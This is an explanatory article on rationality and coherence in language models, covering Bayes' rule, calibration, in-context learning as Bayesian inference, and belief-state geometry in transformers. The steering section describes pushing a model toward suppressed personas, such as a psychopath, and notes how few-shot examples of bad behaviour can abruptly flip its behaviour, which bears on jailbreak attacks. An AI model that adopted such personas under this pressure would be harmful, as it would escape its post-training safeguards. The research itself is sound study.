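# Rationality, coherence and cognitive biases in AI reasoners

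## What counts as rational, and how a language model works

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. People ask systems that run on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to estimate the chance that a treatment will work, revise an estimate after a new test result, or choose between two investments. Long before these systems existed, statisticians, philosophers and economists worked out senses in which such answers can be rational or irrational. Probability theory has rules for how estimates must be consistent with one another and how evidence should change them, and decision theory has rules for choices.

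Researchers who study the rationality of AI reasoners compare what models do with those rules. They also look for cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists have catalogued in people, and try to find their causes. Some ask, more speculatively, whether more capable systems will come to behave like consistent agents pursuing goals. "Coherence" has several meanings across this work, and a model can be coherent in one sense but not another.

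### From a prompt to an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. A separate procedure then picks a token and adds it to the end of the text. The model runs again on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds.

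Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service system has only four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The picking procedure can always take the top token, and then the same prompt yields the same answer so long as the hardware and software behave identically. Often it draws at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities. Before the draw it divides every score by a number T, the temperature:

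pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads them more evenly across tokens.

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
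| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

So a model may answer the same question differently from one time to the next, even if only the random draw changes. An experimenter who wants to know what a model tends to do has to ask the question many times.

A second complication is that two different numbers can be taken for "the model's probability" that a claim is true. One is the probability of the token "yes" after a question about the claim. The other is a figure the model writes out, such as "70%", which is itself text generated token by token. Neither is obviously a degree of belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a next-token probability concerns what is likely to come next in a text, while a degree of belief concerns whether a whole proposition is true.

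Inside the network, each token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes how the stream works in the transformer, the dominant design for language models. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it twice. First an attention module adds information from earlier positions in the text, and then a small network (a multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at the position itself and adds the result. Because layers only add to the stream, at any depth it equals the vector for the original token plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. The model computes the scores for the next token from the stream at the last position, after the last layer.

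Since the stream consists of numbers, researchers can train a probe, which is a simple model, often a logistic regression, to predict some property of the text from the stream alone. If a probe can predict whether a sentence is true, the stream contains that information in a form that a simple model can extract. The network may still not use the information, so Barez and colleagues class probing as correlational evidence. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to alter the numbers and check that the output changes to match.

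### How training shapes the answers

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they run it on a very large body of mostly human text and repeatedly adjust its weights so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. Everything afterwards is post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main techniques are further training on chosen examples, rewarding outputs that human raters prefer, and rewarding correct outputs where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Post-training teaches reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. The model reads this chain along with the question, so its final answer depends on both.

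Norms of rationality may not apply to a language model at all. Hofweber and colleagues call something arational if the norms don't apply to it, as with a toaster, and irrational if they apply and it falls short of them. They class a model with only pretraining as arational, because the goal of pretraining is to match human text, which contains contradictions, and a model that reproduced them would be meeting that goal. They argue that post-training for truthfulness changes the goal and can bring a model under the norms.

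Whether a model's probabilities are coherent matters to users however that argument is resolved. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, describe automated systems that act when a model's probability crosses a threshold, for instance by flagging a claim or calling in a human. If the model gives a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.6, the system's action can depend on whether someone asked about the claim or its negation.

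### Four standards

**Probabilities that agree with one another.** For any claims A and B, the rules are:

- Complement: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Addition: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).
- Conjunction: P(A and B) can never exceed P(A) or P(B).

If the chance of rain is 0.6, the chance of wind is 0.5 and the chance of both is 0.4, then the chance of at least one is 0.7 and the chance of no rain is 0.4. Any other figures for those two would be incoherent. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and most who work in the Bayesian tradition hold that credences must obey the rules of probability. One well-known reason is that someone whose credences break these rules can consider each of several bets fair and yet lose money on the set whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

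**Updating by Bayes' rule.** The complement, addition and conjunction rules apply at a single moment. A person could satisfy them on Monday with 0.7 for rain and 0.3 against, satisfy them again on Tuesday with 0.2 and 0.8, and have learned nothing in between to justify the change. Bayes' rule governs the change:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before the evidence. P(H | E), where the bar means "given", is the posterior, the credence in H after the evidence.

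A file holds personality sketches of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. A sketch drawn at random mentions a love of mathematical puzzles, as do 40% of the engineers' sketches and 20% of the lawyers'. That description fits 12 engineers and 14 lawyers, so the probability that the sketch belongs to an engineer is 12/26, about 46%. The trait is twice as common among the engineers, but "lawyer" is still the better guess because the file has so many more lawyers. In a file of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, 28 engineers and 6 lawyers would fit, and the same sketch would give 82%. The proportion of engineers in the file is the base rate. A person who ignored it and judged by the sketch alone would answer 67% for both files.

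When evidence comes in pieces, each piece multiplies the odds by some factor. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an urn in which the balls are either two thirds red and one third white or the reverse. Each red ball drawn doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each white ball halves them. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, four reds and one white give odds of 8 to 1. Twelve reds and eight whites give 16 to 1, although that sample looks much more mixed.

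**Indifference to irrelevant details.** A judgment should not change when someone reorders the options or rewords the question. A cognitive bias here means a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that should make no difference. Random variation from one attempt to the next does not count as bias. The share of a model's error that comes from this variation is a separate quantity called error-incoherence.

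Making sure that a detail is irrelevant takes care. Li and colleagues asked models "Is it true that the label is not X?" rather than "Is the label not X?", because a negative question in English can sound like a hint. When exactly one of three labels X, Y and Z must apply, "not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event, so giving them different probabilities is hard to justify.

**Consistent preferences.** Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or ranks them equal. Transitivity requires an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, to rank A at least as high as C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea violates transitivity, and might pay a little for each swap until they are back to the drink they started with (a money pump).

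The usual standard for choosing between gambles is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent whose preferences are complete and transitive, and meet two further conditions on gambles, chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The theorem doesn't restrict how much the agent values each outcome, so two agents can choose differently and both be consistent. If the choice is between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, an agent whose utility is the number of dollars takes the gamble (50 against 40), while one whose utility is the square root of the dollars takes the $40 (6.3 against 5).

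### Coherent, calibrated, accurate

Probabilities can meet all of these standards and still be a poor guide to the world. Researchers therefore also look at calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and accuracy, which is how close the probabilities come to what happened. A reasoner can easily do well on one of these three counts and badly on another.

Imagine 100 days, half with a cloudy morning and half with a clear one. It rains on 40 of the cloudy days and 10 of the clear ones. Three forecasters each answer two questions a day: will it rain, and will it stay dry?

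| Forecaster | Probability of rain | Probability of no rain | Coherent? | Calibrated? | Mean squared error, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 every day | 0.1 every day | Yes | No | 0.41 |
| Ben | 0.8 if cloudy, 0.2 if clear | 0.5 every day | No | Yes | 0.16 |
| Carla | 0.5 every day | 0.5 every day | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |

Anna's probabilities always sum to one, but they are badly wrong. Ben looks at the sky to estimate the chance of rain, but always uses the long-run average, 0.5, as the chance that the day stays dry. His probabilities therefore sum to 1.3 on cloudy days and 0.7 on clear ones. He is still calibrated, because it rains on exactly 80% of the days to which he gives 0.8 and 20% of those to which he gives 0.2, and half of all days stay dry. Carla's probabilities sum to one and are calibrated, but she knows nothing about any particular day, and Ben's rain forecasts are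 more accurate than hers.

Careful updating does not help Anna either. Bayes' rule determines how much to change a belief given new evidence, but not what to believe at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* discusses this difficulty as the problem of the priors. Suppose a person sees a hundred ravens, all black. Some coherent priors now make the next raven more likely to be black, while other coherent priors make it less likely. Some Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Others add requirements, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

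Coherence has one practical advantage over calibration, because we can measure it without knowing the right answers. We can spot Ben's mistake on a cloudy morning that same morning, without waiting for the outcome.

### People, and why psychologists study models

People fall short of these standards too, and the evidence comes largely from a research programme that Tversky and Kahneman began around 1970. They proposed that people replace hard problems of probability with easier judgments, or heuristics, which usually serve well but sometimes produce large, predictable errors. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes three of them: judging by resemblance, judging by how easily examples come to mind, and adjusting from whatever number is at hand. In one experiment, people read sketches said to be drawn from a file like the one above. One group was told that the file held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers,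 and the other was told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds on "engineer" should have differed between the groups by a factor of 5.44. The two groups gave essentially the same answers, and for a sketch that gave no clue either way, both said 50%. In the urn problem, most people found the five-ball sample the stronger evidence. A rival school, resource-rational analysis, accepts many such findings but disputes that they show irrationality. Thinking takes time and effort, so when both are limited, a shortcut that sometimes errs may be the best policy. That defence depends on the thinker's limits, so applying it to models requires examining their limits separately.

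*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) argues for studying language models with the methods psychologists use to study people. Engineers have built systems that work but that they do not understand, and for many of the leading ones, nobody outside the company can see the weights or the training data, so outside researchers can study only their behaviour. Psychologists have always had to study the human mind this way, and they have decades of experiments designed for it.

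Ku and colleagues organise the methods by three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, and it includes the rules of probability and choice. The algorithmic level describes the procedure the system uses to approximate that solution, and researchers infer this procedure from patterns of error. The implementation level is the physical machinery, such as neurons in a brain or the residual stream in a language model. Under this scheme, Bayes' rule is a useful benchmark even for a system that never calculates it, because the ways the system's behaviour departs from the rule are clues to the procedure it uses.

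Psychologists distinguish competence, what a mind is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Ku and colleagues apply this distinction to language models, which are tested with methods borrowed from psychology. They caution that a model's answer may be marked wrong because of how the question was phrased or how the experimenter scored it, so one failure under one wording is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

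## Whether learning from the prompt is Bayesian inference

A language model can often solve a new case of a task after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt, although its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, puts the highest probability on "Polish" after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and ordinary text contains few lists like this one, so it was unclear where the ability came from.

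Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, attributed in-context learning to the coherence of documents. In their account, a document has a hidden theme or format, which they call a concept, that shapes all of its text. Short biographies, for example, tend to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. If it processes a prompt like any other document, it will infer the concept that the prompt's examples share and continue accordingly. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

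The ideal prediction is then an average over concepts:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts. The second factor is each concept's posterior probability, which depends on how common the concept is in the training text and how well it predicts the prompt.

Suppose the training text contains just two tasks, and both put "yes" or "no" after a film review. In nine tenths of the documents "yes" means that the reviewer liked the film, and in one tenth it means that the film ends happily. Some labels are wrong, so when a reviewer dislikes a film with a happy ending, the label is "yes" 18% of the time under the common task and 90% of the time under the rare one. Each such review labelled "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of the rare task by five. The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 5 to 9 after one review, 25 to 9 after two and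 125 to 9 after three.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the rare task | Probability of "yes" for the next such review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People who call in-context learning Bayesian may mean any of three things. The first is that the best possible predictor of the training text would weight concepts by their posterior probability. The second is that a trained model's outputs come close to that predictor's. The third and strongest claim is that the network computes something like a posterior in its activations as it produces an answer. These claims need different evidence, but people arguing about this topic often switch between them.

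### The best possible predictor

The claim about the best predictor is nearly true by definition. If each document comes from a concept, the probability of the next word given the words so far is the weighted average above, and pretraining rewards a model for matching that probability.

Prompts complicate this because a list of separate examples looks odd as a document. A prompt might follow "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography seldom does. Such jumps could lead even an ideal predictor to infer the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues studied the problem with hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving between hidden states with probabilities set by the concept. They proved that the ideal predictor still makes the best possible prediction as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps destroy. Longer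 examples help. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt occurs in the training text.

They also trained small transformers on about 10 million tokens of synthetic text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When all the training text came from one concept, extra examples did not help. The models also failed on prompts from five new concepts. A Bayesian who gave those concepts a prior of zero would fail too, since no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero. But if large models can learn tasks that their training text never contained, either their priors are much broader than a list of past tasks or the Bayesian account is wrong.

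*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) makes the strongest-sounding statement of the Bayesian view. It splits a model's expected squared error into two parts. The "Bayes gap" is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the ideal Bayesian one, and the "posterior variance" is the error that remains even for the ideal predictor. If the posterior for some quantity has mean 3 and variance 4, a model that answers 5 has an expected squared error of 4 + 4 = 8, and no predictor can get below 4. This split holds for any predictor, however inaccurate, so it cannot by itself show that language models are Bayesian.

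The more substantive theorem gives an upper bound on the Bayes gap that shrinks as the training prompts become longer and more numerous. It assumes that each prompt consists of independent noisy examples of a single function, drawn from one of a fixed number of families. It also assumes that the functions and inputs are bounded, that the ideal prediction changes smoothly with the examples, and that training finds the weights with the lowest training error. Finally, the network must use "uniform attention", which averages the examples with equal weight and so ignores their order. Language models in use have ordinary attention, and the order of examples does affect them. Wakayama and Suzuki also trained a GPT-2-type network with ordinary attention on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions. Its error closely followed the ideal predictor's, and after a few examples it approached the error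 of a predictor given the correct family. This result supports the claim about outputs for synthetic regression problems.

### How many tasks it takes to generalize

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's prior has to be a list of the tasks in its training data. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. Each example shows eight numbers and their weighted sum with some noise added, and the model has to predict the sum for a new set of numbers. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in the training data.

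Two ideal predictors can be calculated exactly in this setting. One has a prior that covers only the training tasks, so it works out which of them best fits the prompt. The other has a prior over all possible lists of weights and is equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks the estimated weights towards zero. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, which handles new tasks as well as any predictor can. Further training on the same tasks moved the model towards the first predictor below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and towards ridge regression above it.

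Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because the Bayesian predictor for the data the model had seen is the one that uses the list, and it would have had a lower training error. They also checked whether the transformer had merely memorised a blurred version of the list. A predictor that used the list with the best possible amount of blur still did worse than the transformer on new tasks.

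Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, looked at the same behaviour and called it Bayesian. They treat the memorizing predictor and the generalizing one as two hypotheses, and training as evidence about which to use. The model's output is a weighted average of the two predictions. If w is the weight on memorizing, then

log [w / (1 − w)] = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C

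Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage on the training data, and C is a penalty for its extra complexity. α and γ control how fast evidence builds up. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data with standard software and taking the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its file grows with the number of tasks.

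Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage in fit, and the model generalizes. That advantage grows with N, so after enough training the model may switch to memorizing. Other researchers had already seen transformers lose the ability to generalize in this way. With very many tasks, the penalty is large and the two predictors give similar answers, so the switch happens very late or never.

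Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on classification, and on guessing the contents of urns from a series of draws. They fitted only three numbers in each setting, across checkpoints from 11 training runs, and the formula also predicted runs left out of the fit. In the regression setting it explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions. Unlike Raventós and colleagues, they found that even with many tasks, their models kept drifting slowly towards memorizing, which suggests that the threshold depends partly on training time.

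On this account, whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Generalizing is not optimal given the training data alone, but it can be optimal for a learner that starts with a preference for simple solutions. This is reasonable, though it makes the claim harder to refute, because any departure from one prior can be answered by proposing another. The claim is not empty, because it led to successful predictions on new runs. However, those predictions come from small networks with two obvious strategies available, and nobody yet knows how to count the "tasks" in a large collection of web text.

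### Steering as a change of prior

Examples in the prompt may act as evidence, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that activation steering acts on the prior. To steer a model, researchers average its activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) on text that shows some trait, and do the same for contrasting text. They then add a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the activations at one layer while the model runs.

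Bigelow and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and with five personas that its post-training suppresses, such as a psychopath and a moral nihilist. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, after up to 128 examples of answers in character. Their formula for the log odds of an answer in character is

log odds = a·m + b + γ N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, N is now the number of examples, and b stands for the model's initial leaning. Steering shifts the log odds by the same amount however many examples the prompt contains, which is how a change of prior would behave. In the film-review case, steering that raised the prior odds on the rare task from 1 to 9 to even odds would leave the force of each example unchanged. One example would then bring the probability to 0.83 instead of 0.36.

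The formula fitted held-out data closely, with a correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples it takes for the model to adopt each persona (0.97). Near that threshold, a little more steering or a few more examples can change the model's behaviour abruptly, which matters for attacks that fill a prompt with examples of bad behaviour.

The fit shows that steering and examples add up on the scale of log odds. This doesn't establish that the model has a prior, since many formulas with no Bayesian interpretation also add terms on that scale. The exponent also departs from Bayes' rule, under which the log odds should grow in proportion to N if the examples are independent and support the same conclusion equally strongly. If α were 0.5, a hundred examples would count only as much as ten should. Bigelow and colleagues also report that very strong steering breaks the pattern, that steering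 had no clear effect on some models, and that the formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual answers.

### The martingale test

Researchers who fit a Bayesian model to a curve can adjust the prior to improve the fit. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked instead for a property that any Bayesian must have, regardless of the prior, when the order of the data carries no information.

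Their example is a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have finished. The company gives these results to a language model and has it generate the other 50 one at a time, adding each generated patient to the prompt. The company repeats this many times and averages the outcomes to decide whether to continue the trial. For this to make sense, the model's average prediction must not drift as it generates more patients, because generated patients contain no new information about the drug. This requirement is called the martingale property, and it means that the expected value of a future prediction equals the present prediction.

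A Bayesian who starts with all recovery rates equally likely, and sees 5 of 8 patients recover, gives the next patient a (5 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.6 probability of recovering. If that patient recovers, the prediction for the following one rises to 7/11, about 0.64. Otherwise it falls to 6/11, about 0.55. The average of these two predictions, weighted by their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, is exactly 0.6.

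This holds for any exchangeable sequence, meaning one whose probability stays the same under any reordering. Patient 51 and patient 100 can swap places without changing that probability, so given the first 50 results they must have the same probability of recovery. Averaging over the possible results in between doesn't change this. A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti also shows that, under mild conditions, every exchangeable set of predictions can be written as a Bayesian average over some hidden quantity, such as a recovery rate. So a model that fails the martingale test is not making Bayesian predictions for exchangeable data under any prior.

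Falck and colleagues ran the test on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4, and compared each with the range of results from a Bayesian reference model. With 50 observed yes-or-no outcomes and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 generated outcomes, failures were more common. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model clearly failed except GPT-3.5, which departed from the reference in other versions of the experiment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers also measured how fast each model's uncertainty about the underlying rate shrank as the data grew. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data.

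Some failures on long runs may occur simply because more steps give a model more chances to go off track. With a 1% chance at each step, the chance of it happening at least once in 100 steps is 63%. Falck and colleagues kept the runs fairly short and removed outliers, so this is unlikely to explain all the failures. They suggest that instruction tuning may be why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the yes-or-no data. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the results do not show how current models would do.

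A better defense of the Bayesian view is that order usually matters in ordinary text. A reader who sees a column of numbers may reasonably suspect a trend, and a Bayesian who gives some weight to trends will make different predictions for the next entry and the fiftieth. The failures therefore rule out only a Bayesian who is certain that order is irrelevant, not one who is unsure. But the drug company designed its trial so that order would be irrelevant, and it still needs predictions that respect that design.

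### What sensitivity to order costs

Shuffling the examples in a prompt gives a more direct test. If the examples are exchangeable, the posterior is the same for every order, so if a model's answers change with the order, they cannot all match that posterior. Xie and colleagues tested their own small transformers on ten sets of four examples, trying all 24 orders of each set, and found differences in accuracy of 10% to 40%. GPT-3 was known to vary in a similar way.

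Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such results refute exact Bayesian inference, and ask how much the departures from it increase log loss. Log loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to what came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of one bit and 0.25 gives two. They prove that the average extra loss from using a single order, compared with an ideal Bayesian, equals the extra loss of a predictor that averages over all the orders plus a penalty for using one order instead of the average. The title refers to this split, because a model's predictions may come close to the Bayesian answer when averaged over orders, even if its answer for a given order is off.

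After 256 yes-or-no examples, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. Both figures include a small adjustment that keeps any probability from reaching zero. On other tasks, the extra loss due to order varied widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, averaging over orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's loss by about 0.003 bits per question. When the model answered factual questions from retrieved passages, averaging over passage orders lowered its loss by about 0.15 bits per token, ten times the reduction for Llama-3.1-8B.

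A model's probabilities can vary a lot with the order of the prompt's contents even when the average loss in bits is small. Suppose the Bayesian answer is 0.6, and a model says 0.5 under one order and 0.7 under another. The average extra loss is only about 0.03 bits, but a system that acts whenever the probability passes 0.65 would act only in the second case. Log loss is a sensible measure for someone who wants good predictions over a long series, but for someone who has to make one decision from one prompt, the variation between orders matters more than Chlon and colleagues' figures suggest.

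They also found that one source of the sensitivity is the information transformers receive about each token's position. When the researchers restarted the position count at the beginning of every example, the variation between orders in Qwen2.5-7B fell by a factor of about 21, and accuracy fell slightly. Small transformers they trained without position information showed practically no variation. But restarting the count seriously hurt performance in a task where the first example had a special meaning. A model needs position information to read ordinary text, which fits the defender's reply about order.

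### Whether the network computes a posterior

Chlon and colleagues also looked at what happens inside the network, which none of these results show. For a series of ones and zeros, a Bayesian needs only the number of ones and the length of the series. A probe could read both from the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B almost perfectly. To test whether the network uses them, the researchers copied a small part of the activations from one prompt to another with different counts. This restored 85% to 88% of the difference in the output scores, while copying a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

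So the network keeps a count and uses it. A predictor that just repeats the observed frequency would do that too, so we have to look at the outputs to tell it from a Bayesian one. After one success in one trial, the observed frequency is 100%, while a Bayesian predictor gives success a lower probability. With four examples, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions, averaged over orders, were about 0.01 bits from the Bayesian answer and about 0.15 bits from the observed frequency. With 256 examples, the two answers are too similar for the comparison to distinguish between the predictors.

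Even the small-sample result doesn't show that the network represents a posterior. The drug-trial calculation above added one to the successes, added two to the trials, and divided. This rule gives exactly the same answers as Bayesian inference with a uniform prior, but applying it doesn't require considering how likely each recovery rate is. A network could learn such a rule and give Bayesian answers without representing a distribution over recovery rates in its activations. To test whether transformers represent whole distributions, researchers have used processes with hidden states. An ideal observer's probabilities over those states, called its belief state, form a distinctive geometric pattern that researchers can look for with a probe.

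## How transformers represent belief states

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence of tokens by moving between states that an observer cannot see. At every step it emits a token and either stays in the same state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer who knows these probabilities can predict future tokens as well as possible by keeping a credence in each hidden state and updating it after every token. These credences make up the observer's belief state, which contains all the information from past tokens that helps predict future ones.

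Suppose the belief state gives state i the probability b(i), and the next token is x. The new probability of state j is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / Σᵢ b(i) P(x | i)

where P(x, j | i) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to j. Take two states, A and B, that each persist with probability 0.9. A emits "1" 80% of the time, B does so 30% of the time, and otherwise they emit "0". From an even start, seeing a "1" raises the probability of A to 0.40/0.55, or 0.73. The process may then switch states, which brings the figure back to 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.68. The probability that the next token is "1" has risen from 0.55 to 0.64.

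In the drug trial, a predictor needed only the number of recoveries and the number of patients, but here it also needs the order of the tokens. After "1" and then "0" the probability of A is 0.40, but after "0" and then "1" it is 0.51, because the later token is better evidence about the current state. A network that only counted ones would predict these sequences badly.

### The shape of the beliefs

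If the tokens are more informative, some beliefs become unreachable. If A emits "1" 95% of the time and B does so 5% of the time, the probability of A lies between 0.65 and 0.90 after any "1" and between 0.10 and 0.35 after any "0", so no sequence leads to a probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Each range also contains a gap. After a "1", the probability is below 0.83 if the previous token was "0" and above 0.87 if it was "1". Every earlier token splits the ranges again, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself. In the first example, the evidence is weaker, so the ranges overlap and leave no gaps. With three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The generalization of this triangle to any number of states is called a simplex.

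Two belief states can also differ even when they give the same prediction for the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees "10" knows that one of the fixed digits comes next, but not which one. Both should give 0 and 1 a 50% probability each. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second, so an observer who merged the two beliefs would predict it less accurately.

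This is a reason to expect that a network trained only to predict the next token will represent more than the next token. The argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which have to pass everything they need from one step to the next in a single list of numbers. A transformer can use all the earlier tokens at every position, so Shai and colleagues treated the idea as a hypothesis to test in transformers.

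### The Mess3 experiment

The main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or either of the other two with probability 0.075 each. The ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state can be plotted as points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state, and these points form a fractal.

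Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers to predict these tokens. Its training data did not include the hidden states. For every possible input, they calculated the ideal belief state b and recorded the final residual stream a. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and constant c that make Wa + c as close as possible to b. The resulting two-dimensional view of the residual stream closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

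A flexible enough fit can find a pattern in noise, so they ran several controls:

- At earlier points in training the fractal was blurred or absent, and it sharpened as the network's predictions improved.
- A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%.
- When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

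To test whether a network represents more than next-token probabilities, Shai and colleagues needed a process other than Mess3, whose belief states are linear functions of those probabilities. They used one that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. No single layer of the trained network contained the full pattern of belief states, but all the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between ideal beliefs with an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

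### How attention builds a belief

The update formula calculates each belief from the one before. A layer of attention works on all positions at once and can only add up contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined the weights and activations of one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 to see how they get around this. Straight after attention, the residual stream held a different fractal, which matched a simpler formula:

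constrained belief in s = P(s) + Σₖ [P(s | token k) − P(s)]

Each token adds a correction to the starting probability, computed as if it were the only token. Older tokens get smaller corrections because the process may have changed state since. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, and the network's attention weights fell off at almost exactly this rate.

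Adding corrections works well when each token is weak evidence. With x = 0.15 and tokens that match the state 60% of the time, one token raises the probability of its state from 0.33 to 0.60. A second identical token brings the sum to 0.75, close to the ideal observer's 0.73. But a long run of the token brings it to 0.93, well above the correct 0.82. In the version of Mess3 that Shai and colleagues used, two identical tokens would bring the sum to 1.29, and a probability can't exceed 1. The multilayer perceptron that follows attention corrects for this by stretching and compressing the pattern until it matches the ideal one.

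The theory also predicted when a network with one attention head would fail. If x is above one third, 1 − 3x is negative, so a token that favours a state at one step counts against it at the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head should not be able to represent this reversal. Networks with one head did perform worse, and adding a second head, whose contributions pointed in the opposite direction, solved the problem.

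A one-layer network computes its belief at each position afresh from the tokens, whereas an observer would revise an earlier belief. The finished belief at one position comes after attention, so it cannot feed into the calculation at the next position. Piotrowski and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as constrained Bayesian updating, and the outputs can match Bayes' rule. Deeper networks could pass partial beliefs forward, but these experiments do not show whether they do.

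### Several hidden variables at once

A text depends on many hidden variables, such as its topic, its tone and who is speaking. A joint belief over them all quickly becomes unmanageably large. Five variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a joint belief needs 242 probabilities (the last follows because they sum to one). If the variables are independent given the tokens, five separate beliefs contain the same information in 10 probabilities, two for each variable.

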